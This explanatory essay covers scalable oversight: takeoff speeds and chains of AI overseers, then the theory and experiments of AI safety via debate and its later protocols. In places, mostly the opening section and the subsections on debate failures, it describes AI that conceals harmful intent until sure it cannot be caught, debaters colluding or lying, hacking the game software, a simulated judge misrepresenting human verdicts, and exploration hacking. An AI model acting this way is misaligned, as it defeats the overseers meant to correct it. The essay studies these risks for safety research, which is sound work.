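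Yudkowsky's most troubling example for oversight is an AI whose ability to hide the meaning of its actions from its operators grows smoothly. When it can hide 95 percent of that meaning, it has reason to do nothing suspicious, because it doesn't want to be caught. Once it is certain that it can hide everything, it has reason to act, so a small increase in ability completely changes its behavior. An earlier system may avoid some harmful actions only because it expects people to detect them, and he predicted that its operators would be pleased with how good it was. In an overseer chain, they would then trust it to judge the next model.

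Christiano conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds. A rule that keeps AI out of AI research can therefore give people more time but still leave a large capability jump when it ends, unless they use that time to prepare for the jump.

The exchange settled little. The two had trouble finding a bet that they disagreed on and that would resolve early enough to be useful. Yudkowsky's examples do show that a chain needs more than a slightly weaker system. That system also has to arrive early enough, judge well, and behave the same way it would if it could get away with more.

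### Whether earlier systems teach the right lessons

In April 2022, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the amplification paper, explicitly connected takeoff and oversight in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, a piece on risks from AI. He argued that if takeoff is fast, the danger never looks much more obvious than it already does, so people motivated by catastrophic risk will do most of the alignment research. They face a technical problem and try to solve it. If takeoff is slow, many alignment problems will first appear in weaker commercial systems, and companies will work on them to sell their products. Researchers who worry about catastrophe should then look ahead for problems this larger workforce will neglect.

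Shlegeris had come to see amplification and debate as things developers would do anyway, at least in simple versions, because people who are used to getting answers from AI systems will naturally ask those systems to help evaluate the next one. His slogan, which he called slightly exaggerated, was "IDA is futurism, not a proposal", where IDA (iterated distillation and amplification) is another name for iterated amplification. He thought Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who worked on debate, had contributed by thinking through how far such practices can go, though he was unsure whether developers would use the techniques to their limits. He said he had been confused about what kind of work these researchers thought they were doing because he had assumed fast takeoff without noticing. This is one reader's reconstruction, though he was unusually well placed to make it.

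The alignment researcher John Wentworth agreed that the two worlds differ but doubted that slow takeoff would make the danger more obvious. He argued that developers train systems to look good, which includes training them to hide their problems, and gave RLHF as an example already in use. Because a hidden problem looks the same as no problem, the systems that seem most successful will be those whose faults are hardest to see.

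Others in the discussion expected ordinary users to notice when a system was slightly misaligned, as many had noticed that Facebook's news feed pursued clicks in ways they disliked. Wentworth answered that Facebook changes its metrics when people complain, which removes the faults people can see. Faults that nobody notices or traces to the feed remain, and fixing the visible ones may create more of them. On this view, a long series of weaker systems helps a chain of overseers only if people's tests reveal more than ordinary use does. Otherwise, each generation makes people more confident in methods that have been selected for hiding faults.

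Lessons can also fail to transfer when people do see the faults. Another commenter imagined a team that gets a self-driving car to behave in simulation by adding 1,001 patches, such as a small built-in preference for looking at street signs. The team would learn nothing from those patches about how to align a more general system. A gradual takeoff could produce a lot of work like this, with very little that a later overseer could use.

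### Small steps and too little time

A continuous takeoff can still be fast, and some forecasts leave an overseer chain very little time. Christiano told Filan that his best guess was one to five years between AI that has effectively doubled human productivity and AI that has made human labor obsolete, and he thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of it taking only a month. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman AI follows within a year. If each stage of an overseer chain took four months, Christiano's range would leave room for three to fifteen stages, while a month would be too short for even one.

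Christiano expects takeoff to take years, not decades, because the cost of running a given AI system halves in roughly a year. This hardly matters while AI does little of the world's work. Once AI systems can replace researchers, halving their cost is more like doubling the number of researchers, who then bring the next halving sooner, and none of this requires a jump.

He sketched a possible schedule in the debate with Yudkowsky. After AI first doubles the speed of AI research, the speed might double again in six months, then in three, and so on. If the speed stays constant between doublings, each interval contains as much progress as people alone would have made in a year. Suppose that this amount is the capability gap at every stage and that checking a system takes two months.

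| Stage | Research speed, relative to people alone | Cycle time, in months | Time left after the check, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 times | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 times | 1.5 | None: 0.5 short |
| 4 | 16 times | 0.75 | None: 1.25 short |

The gap is the same at every stage, and an overseer that can bridge the first could bridge them all if it had enough time. But the chain fails in the third stage, which begins nine months after the first. The method is sound, and nothing in the first two stages suggests otherwise, but it is too slow for the third.

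People may also be less careful when steps are small. The essay *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* considers the first nuclear test, which some feared might ignite the atmosphere, and the particle collider at CERN. Each had a clear moment when the danger would begin, and the essay suggests that people would probably halt such a project if someone made a clear and credible case that it was dangerous. When capabilities grow slowly, researchers seem more likely to take each step without careful evaluation. This generalizes from very few examples, as the essay notes, but the concern applies to the third stage in the table. Skipping the check there would put the developer back on schedule, and the model would be no further ahead of its predecessor than the last two models were of theirs.

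One commenter on Shlegeris's post pointed out that a takeoff lasting *N* years is too short if safety research takes *N* + 1, however large *N* is. Extra researchers can't always make up the difference, because some work has to happen in sequence. The same AI that speeds up research could also speed up checking. If the two-month check shrank to one month in the second stage and two weeks in the third, the developer would finish every check on time. But the whole check would have to speed up, including any part that people have to do themselves.

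## Debate with a limited judge and unlimited debaters

Iterated amplification needs an overseer at least as strong as the model in training. In debate, the overseer can be far weaker, because a second AI system, as strong as the first, points out the first one's faults. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, after finding it while trying to understand amplification better. They proved that in an idealized game, a judge with modest computing power can settle very hard questions by listening to two debaters with unlimited computing power.

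### The game

Call the debaters Alice and Bob. One debate goes as follows:

1. Alice and Bob see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the debate and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so neither profits from letting the other's false claim stand.

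Developers would train the debaters through self-play, in which a model improves by playing against itself, as Go programs do. After training, the model can answer questions without holding a debate.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument that both debaters consider decisive, and nothing about beaches or the weather. If Alice had switched to Hawaii on her second turn, she should have lost, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. This rule would seem harsh between people, but it keeps the debate short.

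The debaters can give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater can win by admitting ignorance if it can justify that ignorance, and it can defeat an argument by exposing a single flaw. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth convincingly, but if it fails, the same training teaches them to lie skillfully.

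### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem as the problem gets larger. A method runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. For *n* = 60, *n*<sup>3</sup> is 216,000, whereas 2<sup>*n*</sup> is more than a billion billion. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

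A computer can check a proposed solution to an NP problem in polynomial time, even if finding one might take far longer. Suppose a host wants to seat 60 guests at three tables so that no two people who dislike each other share a table. Checking a plan involves at most 1,770 pairs of guests, but there are about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> ways to assign the guests to tables. Computer scientists often regard the conjecture that some NP problems cannot be solved in polynomial time (P ≠ NP) as the most fundamental in their field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*.

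PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. It includes all of NP, because a computer can try every candidate solution, such as a seating plan, in turn and reuse the same memory for each. It also includes problems such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Even if someone proposes a winning first move, checking it is hard, because the player must be able to win against every possible sequence of replies.

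Irving and colleagues matched these classes with ways to train an AI system, treating the judge as a polynomial-time program.

| Statements before the judge decides | What the judge can settle | Class | Matching form of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Questions the judge can answer alone | P | Learning from the judge's own answers |
| One | Whether a proposed solution works | NP | Reinforcement learning on the judge's verdicts |
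| Two | Whether a solution survives every single objection | Σ<sub>2</sub>P, one level above NP | A game of two turns |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | Whether it survives objections, replies to them, and so on | PSPACE | A full debate |

### Why one path can be enough

In an example game, Alice and Bob alternate for 30 turns, choosing left or right each time. A simple rule determines the winner from the finished sequence of choices. The debaters argue over whether Alice, who goes first, can force a win.

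There are 2<sup>30</sup>, or 1,073,741,824, possible endings. A judge who examined one every second would need 34 years. With enough computing power, a debater can work backwards from the endings. Bob makes the last choice, so he wins if at least one of his options at that point favors him. One turn earlier, Alice wins if at least one option leads to a position from which Bob can't win. By repeating this reasoning back to the first turn, the debater can work out which player can force a win.

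The judge only has to read the 30 choices and apply the rule to the one ending they reach. With perfect play on both sides, Alice wins if she can force a win and Bob wins otherwise, so the winner of this single game gives the answer for the whole tree. The judge can ignore the other billion endings because the debaters took them into account when choosing their moves. By contrast, a complete written strategy for Alice would have to cover every combination of Bob's 15 choices, or 32,768 endings. Adding two turns quadruples the number of endings but adds only two choices to what the judge reads.

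Many questions that don't look like games can be put in this form. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2<sup>30</sup>. She must then give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that they add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false. Bob picks a half with a false count, and Alice splits it again. After 30 splits, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

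The same halving works for any deterministic computation that uses a limited amount of memory. Alice states what the memory contains at the midpoint and at the end, Bob says which half of the run is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. This is why a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE when both debaters play optimally. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to work on abstract computing machines by Chandra and others in 1981.

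Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) consider it unlikely that any AI, however superhuman, will solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone PSPACE ones. An AI is more likely to outdo people by having learned facts about the world that they haven't.

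### What an unbounded gap means

Debate "tolerates an unbounded gap" in the sense that the judge is limited to polynomial time, the debaters can have any amount of computing power, and giving both debaters more doesn't require a better judge. In theory, a debate judge can therefore still oversee the debaters after a capability jump that would be too large for an amplified overseer.

The debaters, however, have to be close in ability. Irving and colleagues warn that if Alice is too strong, she may tell lies that Bob can't refute. Even a small weakness can matter in a long debate. Suppose Bob can win a 30-turn debate only by making the one right choice on each of his 15 turns. If he finds the right choice 95 percent of the time, he wins 46 percent of these debates, and if he finds it 99 percent of the time, he wins 86 percent.

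In self-play, a new model debates a copy of itself, so the debaters remain equally strong even after a jump in capability. A laboratory might prefer to pair the new model with the previous one, which people already trust, but the debaters would then be unequal and the method would fail. Equal strength isn't sufficient, though. Li and colleagues note that the 2018 protocol fails for equally powerful debaters with limited computing power, because one of them can make an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument whose flaw neither can find.

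The theorem also covers only gaps in computing power, not gaps in access to evidence. If only the debaters have seen how a coin landed, the judge can't learn from their arguments alone whether it was heads. For debate to help in such cases, a debater must be able to reveal some of its private information in a form it can't fake.

### A judge who makes mistakes

The theorem assumes a judge who is slow but never wrong, whereas people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. If Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob's refutation may depend on premises that the judge rejects. Alice then wins, and training teaches both debaters to use the falsehood. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving better judges more weight, training judges, and identifying the questions on which human verdicts can't be trusted. They expect that above some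 threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit the method, but whether people are above that threshold is an empirical question.

A judge may also have to rule on things she doesn't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to one inference, which she might be able to check from its form without knowing what the terms mean. She could still miss a subtle error if the other debater didn't point it out.

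In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might argue that a model trained by debate is safe. They expect the judge's random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones. Lechner and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this. They constructed a problem on which debaters who cooperate to learn the truth make fewer than nine mistakes on average with a perfect judge, however many questions they face. If the judge errs in an average of *k* randomly chosen rounds, any strategy makes at least 1.5*k* mistakes on average. In other constructed problems, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to *k* times the number made with a perfect judge. These worst cases rule out a general guarantee that random errors will average out, but they don't show that ordinary debates are this fragile.

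### Debaters who stop competing

The judge relies on each debater to expose the other, and learns nothing useful if they cooperate to deceive her. They might agree on the same false answer or stage an argument about something trivial. Rewarding both debaters for honesty could encourage such cooperation, because without an independent definition of honesty, they could earn the reward by telling consistent lies. A sufficiently capable debater might also break into the software that runs the game and make both sides win forever. Its opponent could win by reporting the attempt, but only if it still wants to beat the other debater. Self-play may make this less certain, because both debaters are copies of the same model, and if one is motivated to spare its opponent, the other probably is too.

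Developers may not have enough human time to judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues propose training another model to predict the human verdicts. Buhl and colleagues point out that this simulated judge could deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps colluding with the system being trained.

### Whether training finds the winning strategy

The theorem proves that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but training still has to find it. In one possible failure that Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, so whichever starts lying again first wins. Buhl and colleagues are more concerned about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them. A debater might, for example, hide a good counterargument from people by never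 using it. Buhl and colleagues suggest ways to detect this but say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably.

Lechner and colleagues found a simpler problem in how theorists usually score the second debater. In the worst case, the first debater has the right answer and an unbeatable argument for it, so every reply loses. A debater that considers only its worst case has no reason to choose a good reply over a bad one. In one small game, this gives the first debater a one-in-four chance of opening with a wrong answer, winning, and repeating that answer forever. The problem disappears if the second debater's score includes only the losses it could have avoided. On average, the pair then gives at most 1.5 wrong answers, however long the game lasts.

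In another of their examples, competing debaters can be wrong half the time even with this better scoring, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating agents. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of learning the right answer, and developers can't assume that a system they don't yet trust has that goal.

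It would also be hard to tell from the debates themselves whether training had settled on dishonest play. The forum post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* argues that if a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, a human judge can't distinguish an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. Developers can at least check for one warning sign by asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If those opinions are still swinging at the end, the debate isn't working.

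### The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 weren't good enough to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. An honest debater named the correct digit and a liar named a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels from the digit's strokes, up to a total of four or six, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them.

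The judge was a neural network trained beforehand to recognize digits from randomly chosen pixels. The debaters were untrained and chose their moves with a search algorithm that had full access to the judge and simulated 10,000 continuations before each move. For every image, the liar tried all nine wrong digits and won if any of them succeeded. In another version, the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

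| Accuracy, in percent | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, with random pixels | 48.2 | 59.4 |
| Debate, liar not committed to a digit | 59.7 | 74.4 |
| Debate, liar committed to a digit | 85.2 | 88.9 |

Debate raised accuracy in both versions, but most of the improvement with four pixels came from making the liar commit to one digit. This fits the theory, in which a debater who can't change its story has fewer ways to avoid refutation. Most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and a 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues thought the rules were probably responsible, because debaters couldn't reveal blank pixels, so an honest debater couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where the 8 would have a stroke.

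The experiment showed that two strong searchers could help a judge who saw very little. It didn't test whether training would produce honest debaters, because the researchers assigned the roles and didn't train the debaters. It also differed from the theorem in that its judge lacked information rather than computing power. Later researchers have tested debate in natural language with people and language models.

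### How much of a debate the judge has to read

Even a polynomial-time judge may have to inspect a transcript far too long for a person to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the judge's work by *debate query complexity*, the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect in the question and transcript to reach the right verdict every time. They proved that for the problems debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only logarithmically with the question's size, so doubling the size adds a roughly constant number of bits to inspect.

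Their proof uses *cross-examination*:

1. Alice and Bob hold the original debate.
2. Alice writes out every step of the calculation that the judge would have used to reach a verdict.
3. Bob points to a step that he says is wrong, or to a final result that goes against Alice.
4. The judge reads which step Bob chose, looks up its two inputs and its result, and checks that one step.

If Alice reports a false verdict, at least one step doesn't follow from its inputs, and a capable Bob will find it. Identifying one step out of *m* takes log<sub>2</sub> *m* bits, and looking up the inputs and result takes three more. A calculation with a million steps therefore requires about 23 queries, and one with a trillion steps about 43.

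Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a question a million bits long needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That number is closer to a minimum, because any question whose answer depends on all million bits needs at least about 20 queries, and the number their method uses also depends on the length of the judge's calculation. Even so, a few dozen queries is tiny compared with the length of the transcript.

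Most of these queries only spell out the location of the disputed step, which the judge then checks with one small test, so a person wouldn't have to consider each query as a separate question. If the theory carried over to people, human effort per debate would hardly increase as tasks grew, and reading all of an AI system's output would no longer be the bottleneck.

However, the theorem counts bits, not the hours someone needs to understand them. If training required 10,000 human verdicts, they would take 833 hours at five minutes each. If each disputed step took a full working day to understand, they would take one person about 40 years. A person may also need the surrounding argument to make sense of a step. Buhl and colleagues worry that a debater could define a term differently in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only the last disputed point wouldn't notice.

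Cross-examination also requires a judge whose calculation everyone knows in advance. Alice can write out the steps of a computer program, but not the steps a person takes to decide whether a transit plan is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave human value judgments, judges whose workings are opaque, and debaters with limited computing power as open problems. They also haven't tested whether debates between real language models need so few queries.

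In an overseer chain, some of this work would recur at every stage. Reusing a model that predicts human verdicts from one generation of debaters to the next could save many hours, unless the stronger debaters found arguments that the model wrongly predicted people would accept. People would have to check for such arguments and check whether training had produced strong play on both sides. Debate query complexity doesn't count either task, so a very short cycle could still leave too little time for them.

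## Debate between systems with limited computing power

The 2018 proof assumes that an honest debater can search every branch of an argument, however many there are. Real debaters can't, so one of them can defend a falsehood with an argument so long and difficult that neither side can find the mistake. In 2020, Christiano and Beth Barnes, who tested debate with human debaters, described this as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Theorists have since proposed several protocols to deal with it.

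### A thousand steps and one flaw

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps. The conclusion follows only if every step is true, and one of them is false. Bob has worked out by another route that the conclusion is false, so he knows the argument has a flaw but not where it is. The rules require him to choose one step for the judge to examine. If he picks at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. Otherwise, the judge sees a correct step and Alice wins. Bob would need 693 debates for an even chance of exposing the flaw at least once, and about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance.

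The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he says there must be a flaw somewhere. A dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument of 1,000 steps, and the judge would again find nothing wrong with any step she examined.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the honest debater loses even though both debaters know the right answer. They debate whether a large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and says that none contains a factor. Bob would have to factor the number to know which interval to challenge. When he guesses, she divides that interval into smaller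 ones.

The proof for unlimited debaters doesn't protect against this, because it shows that Bob has a winning reply at every turn but doesn't limit the work needed to find it. Bob could factor the number only if he had unlimited computing power. Being as strong as Alice doesn't help him, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Giving both more computing power wouldn't help, since Alice could choose a larger number.

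Amplification has the same weakness, because a person may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer reliably. Obfuscation emerged naturally in Barnes's experiments, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues think training is likely to lead to it in some settings.

### Writing out the whole argument

One remedy is to require an argument that the other debater can check in full. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define what such a protocol has to achieve:

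- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and Alice argues honestly, she wins with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false and Bob argues honestly, Alice wins with probability at most *s*, whatever she does.

Here *c* must be above one-half and *s* below it. If people always give the same verdict on the same step, the protocol achieves *c* = 1 and *s* = 0, so the honest side always wins. "Doubly efficient" means the protocol limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge needs a fixed number of human judgments, however long the argument is.

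The dishonest debater's extra computing power doesn't help because the opponent can check every step. As in cross-examination, Alice writes out every step, Bob objects to one, and the judge examines only that one. To find a step to object to, Bob works through the same *T* steps himself, which takes time proportional to *T* log *T*, and compares his results with hers. Even if Alice used unlimited computing power to find the most persuasive false step, Bob would still see that it differs from his own.

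The protocol solves the 1,000-step example if Bob can check each step separately. At one second per step, he finishes in 17 minutes and is certain to find the flaw. It also prevents Alice's trick with the prime number. For a 600-digit number, a complete argument might have to rule out about 10<sup>300</sup> possible factors, far more than Alice could write down, while Bob can write out the fast test.

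Bob checks each step by predicting what a person would say about it, and only the judge's final check takes a person's time. After training, the debate continues without people, and developers trust Alice's output only if Bob raises no objection. In the 2018 proposal, the trained model could answer alone, but here a second model must always check it.

People often disagree about a step, so in another version from the 2023 paper, Alice predicts what share of them will agree. In one example, she reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study because its methods are flawed and estimates that three-quarters of human raters would agree with that choice. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters. The guarantee is weaker, with *c* = 3/5 and *s* = 2/5, but repeating the debate strengthens it. The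 honest side would win a majority of 101 independent debates about 98 percent of the time.

This version also requires that small errors in the steps have a limited effect on the conclusion. If every step's probability is off by at most ε, the conclusion's probability must be off by less than *K*ε for some constant *K*. The number of human judgments grows with *K*<sup>2</sup>, so the protocol saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps. For 1,000 steps, that square root is about 32. Even with *K* = 1, the protocol's formula gives about 20 million judgments to settle one objection, though a computer-checked version of the theorem uses different constants.

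Doubly-efficient debate covers questions whose answers a person could, in principle, verify by reading one complete argument of polynomial length. One debater, Alice, may propose the answer herself, such as a plan, if she can justify every step in this way. For a large program, she would have to document how and why each piece works in enough detail to answer any reasonable criticism in advance. The blog post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation can be short for an AI but far too long to write out in a form people can judge. Debaters would then have to split the question and explore only part of the argument, which makes obfuscation possible again.

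### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Prover-estimator debate* uses splitting again but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first released it in 2025 and corrected an error in the main theorem in July 2026. Alice, the *prover*, defends an answer, and Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely her claims are to be true.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small starting reward, which is larger the more they agree.
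2. She says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the probability of each combination of true and false subclaims.
4. If these new estimates imply that his previous one was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains points. If it was wrong in the other direction, she loses points.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat the process on it.
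6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the scoring compares Bob's estimate with that verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The points at stake grow each round, so a debater who has been honest throughout can recover earlier losses when the other is caught.

In the 1,000-step example, Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that it is equally likely to be any of them. This is consistent with his earlier estimate that the conclusion is false, so Alice has no inconsistency to exploit. She then has to pick a step, and Bob considers each one 99.9 percent likely to be true. If she picks at random and says that his estimate is too low, she gains 0.001 points in 999 debates out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 points in the remaining one, for an average gain of exactly zero. Bob has refuted the argument without finding the flaw, because Alice knows no more about its location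 than he does.

But a dishonest Bob can give the same estimates when all 1,000 steps are true. Each estimate is then wrong by only 0.001, so Alice can gain at most 0.001 by challenging one, and she loses the starting reward because Bob has called a true conclusion false. To protect honest provers, the protocol needs arguments in which Bob can't deny the conclusion without being badly wrong about some subclaim.

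Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if an error probability of at most ε in each subclaim guarantees an error probability of at most ρε in the conclusion. The 1,000-step argument has ρ = 1,000, since errors of 0.001 per step are enough to overturn it. Splitting it into halves ten times doesn't help, because each split has ρ = 2 and the ten factors multiply to 1,024.

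Suppose Alice claims that most of 900 studies support a drug, and 600 do. At least 150 of the 600 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. To deny her conclusion, Bob has to give the supporting studies an average one-in-four chance of being wrong, which makes ρ = 4, and Alice can exploit an error that large.

The guarantee has a part for each debater. If Alice can answer every subclaim and finds a ρ-stable way to split the question over *d* rounds, she earns at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> points on average, however powerful Bob is. If she lies, Bob has a strategy with comparable computing power that limits her average to that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. This second part holds even for unstable arguments. Prover-estimator debate therefore makes the 1,000-step example safe, because Alice isn't rewarded for the false argument, but it doesn't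 make the example useful, because she may not be rewarded for a true argument of the same kind.

How much computing counts as "comparable" depends heavily on how many subclaims Alice makes at once. The bound on Bob's computing grows with 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* subclaims, a factor that is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. Putting all 900 studies into one split would make the bound enormous.

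Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that if training reaches a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob plays the best reply to it, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. The guarantee requires that she be unable to answer the subclaims on at most a fraction ε/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> of questions, and that at most the same fraction lack a stable split. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, a guarantee of 95 percent accuracy allows each kind of exception on only about two questions in a million.

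### Drawing a subclaim at random

Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. They showed that stability is equivalent to *fractional block sensitivity* (FBS), a measure from complexity theory of how easily errors in the inputs can change a result. In FBS debate, Bob doesn't estimate whether anything is true.

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true.
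2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, she loses immediately.
3. Otherwise he draws one subclaim at random, and they repeat the process on it.
4. After *d* rounds, a person checks the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her answer was right.

To choose the odds for the draw, Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He keeps the sum of all the weights as small as possible, and this sum is the sensitivity. In the drug example, each of the 600 supporting studies gets a weight of 1/150, so the weights add up to 4. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least 150 of the 600 must be wrong, so a random draw finds a wrong one at least a quarter of the time. If she had claimed support from only 50 of 99 studies, a single error would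 overturn the majority. The sensitivity would be 50, and Bob could object to the argument without reading any of the studies.

In general, Bob draws a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, so a debate of *d* rounds catches a false answer with probability at least ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, this is at least one debate in 1,024, so about 3,100 debates give a 95 percent chance of catching Alice. This is more progress from the 1,000-step example than it seems, because the complete argument can be far larger here. With 99 subclaims in each split, checking everything after five rounds would involve about 9.5 billion claims.

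One of FBS debate's two improvements on the 2025 guarantee is *worst-case correctness*, which means that the guaranteed chance of catching a false answer applies to every individual question, however Alice argues. The 2025 guarantee is an average over many questions, so it allows Alice to be wrong on a small fraction of them, and those could be the questions where a wrong answer does the most harm.

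Honesty is also a *dominant strategy* in FBS debate, so each debater does best by following the protocol honestly, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, possibly in a complicated way, so he may have to find a new one whenever she changes hers. In FBS debate, he can use the same procedure against every opponent. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they haven't trained any debaters to test it.

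FBS debate doesn't solve the 1,000-step example. With a limit of ρ = 4, Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses even if it has no flaw. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn a human judgment is to ask for it. A checker who is right at least 90 percent of the time needs at least 0.8ρ<sup>*d*</sup> judgments, or 800 for the 1,000-step argument. This total includes the judgments Bob makes or predicts as well as the judge's, so the result is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which Bob checks every step and the judge checks only one.

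Getting below this limit would require another form of access to human judgment. Theorists have much stronger protocols for computer programs, which use the program's code. Li and colleagues think it implausible that these could be adapted to people, because that would essentially require reading the code behind human judgment.

### Learning how the judge decides

In the protocols above, the debaters know, or can predict, how the judge would rule on a step. Lechner and colleagues studied debaters who have to learn this. At the start, these debaters know only that the judge is one of a given set. In each round they get a new question, propose an answer and debate it, then see the verdict. They never find out whether their answer was correct.

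The *debate learning dimension* is the largest number of wrong answers an adversary can force by choosing every question and verdict. The adversary's only restriction is that at least one judge in the set could have given all the verdicts so far. Lechner and colleagues proved that the best cooperating debaters who don't use randomness make exactly this many mistakes in the worst case. If the dimension is infinite, no such debaters can be sure of making only finitely many mistakes. The result doesn't carry over to competing debaters, who can do far worse.

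Wrong verdicts do more harm in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary learning. A learner who sees the correct answer after every question, except in *k* rounds where the label is wrong, can keep its mistakes close to *k* over a long run, so its error rate approaches the rate of wrong labels. In debate, mistakes can grow in proportion to *k* times the dimension, though a randomized strategy can keep the average number of mistakes to at most 16 times that product. If a judge is wrong on 1 percent of debates, the debaters could therefore be wrong much more often than that, however long they train.

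These theorems are about how much information the debaters get and don't limit their computing power. Playing the best strategy requires considering every possible continuation before each move, which no real system could do on a large problem. The theorems also treat the cooperating debaters as a single learner, so they don't show how a weaker debater would fare against a stronger one.

### What gap each protocol tolerates

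In all three protocols for debaters with limited computing power, the judge can be far weaker than the debaters. The protocols differ more in how large a gap they allow between the debaters themselves.

| Protocol | What the judge decides | Gap between the debaters | Honest arguments that can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | One disputed step | The dishonest debater can be unlimited if the honest one can work through the whole argument | Arguments short enough to write out in full |
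| Prover-estimator debate | One small claim | Bob needs access to Alice's abilities and more computing time than she uses | Stable arguments whose subclaims Alice can answer |
| FBS debate | One small claim in each repetition | Bob can be much weaker than Alice | The same as in prover-estimator debate |

These differences matter when a chain of overseers faces a jump in capability. In doubly-efficient debate, a laboratory could use its previous, trusted model to check the new one, as long as the old model can follow every written step and predict how people would judge each one. In FBS debate, the old model could also play Bob, who only analyzes how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. The proof puts no limit on Alice's power, but it assumes that people can tell whether a conclusion follows from its subclaims in the way she says.

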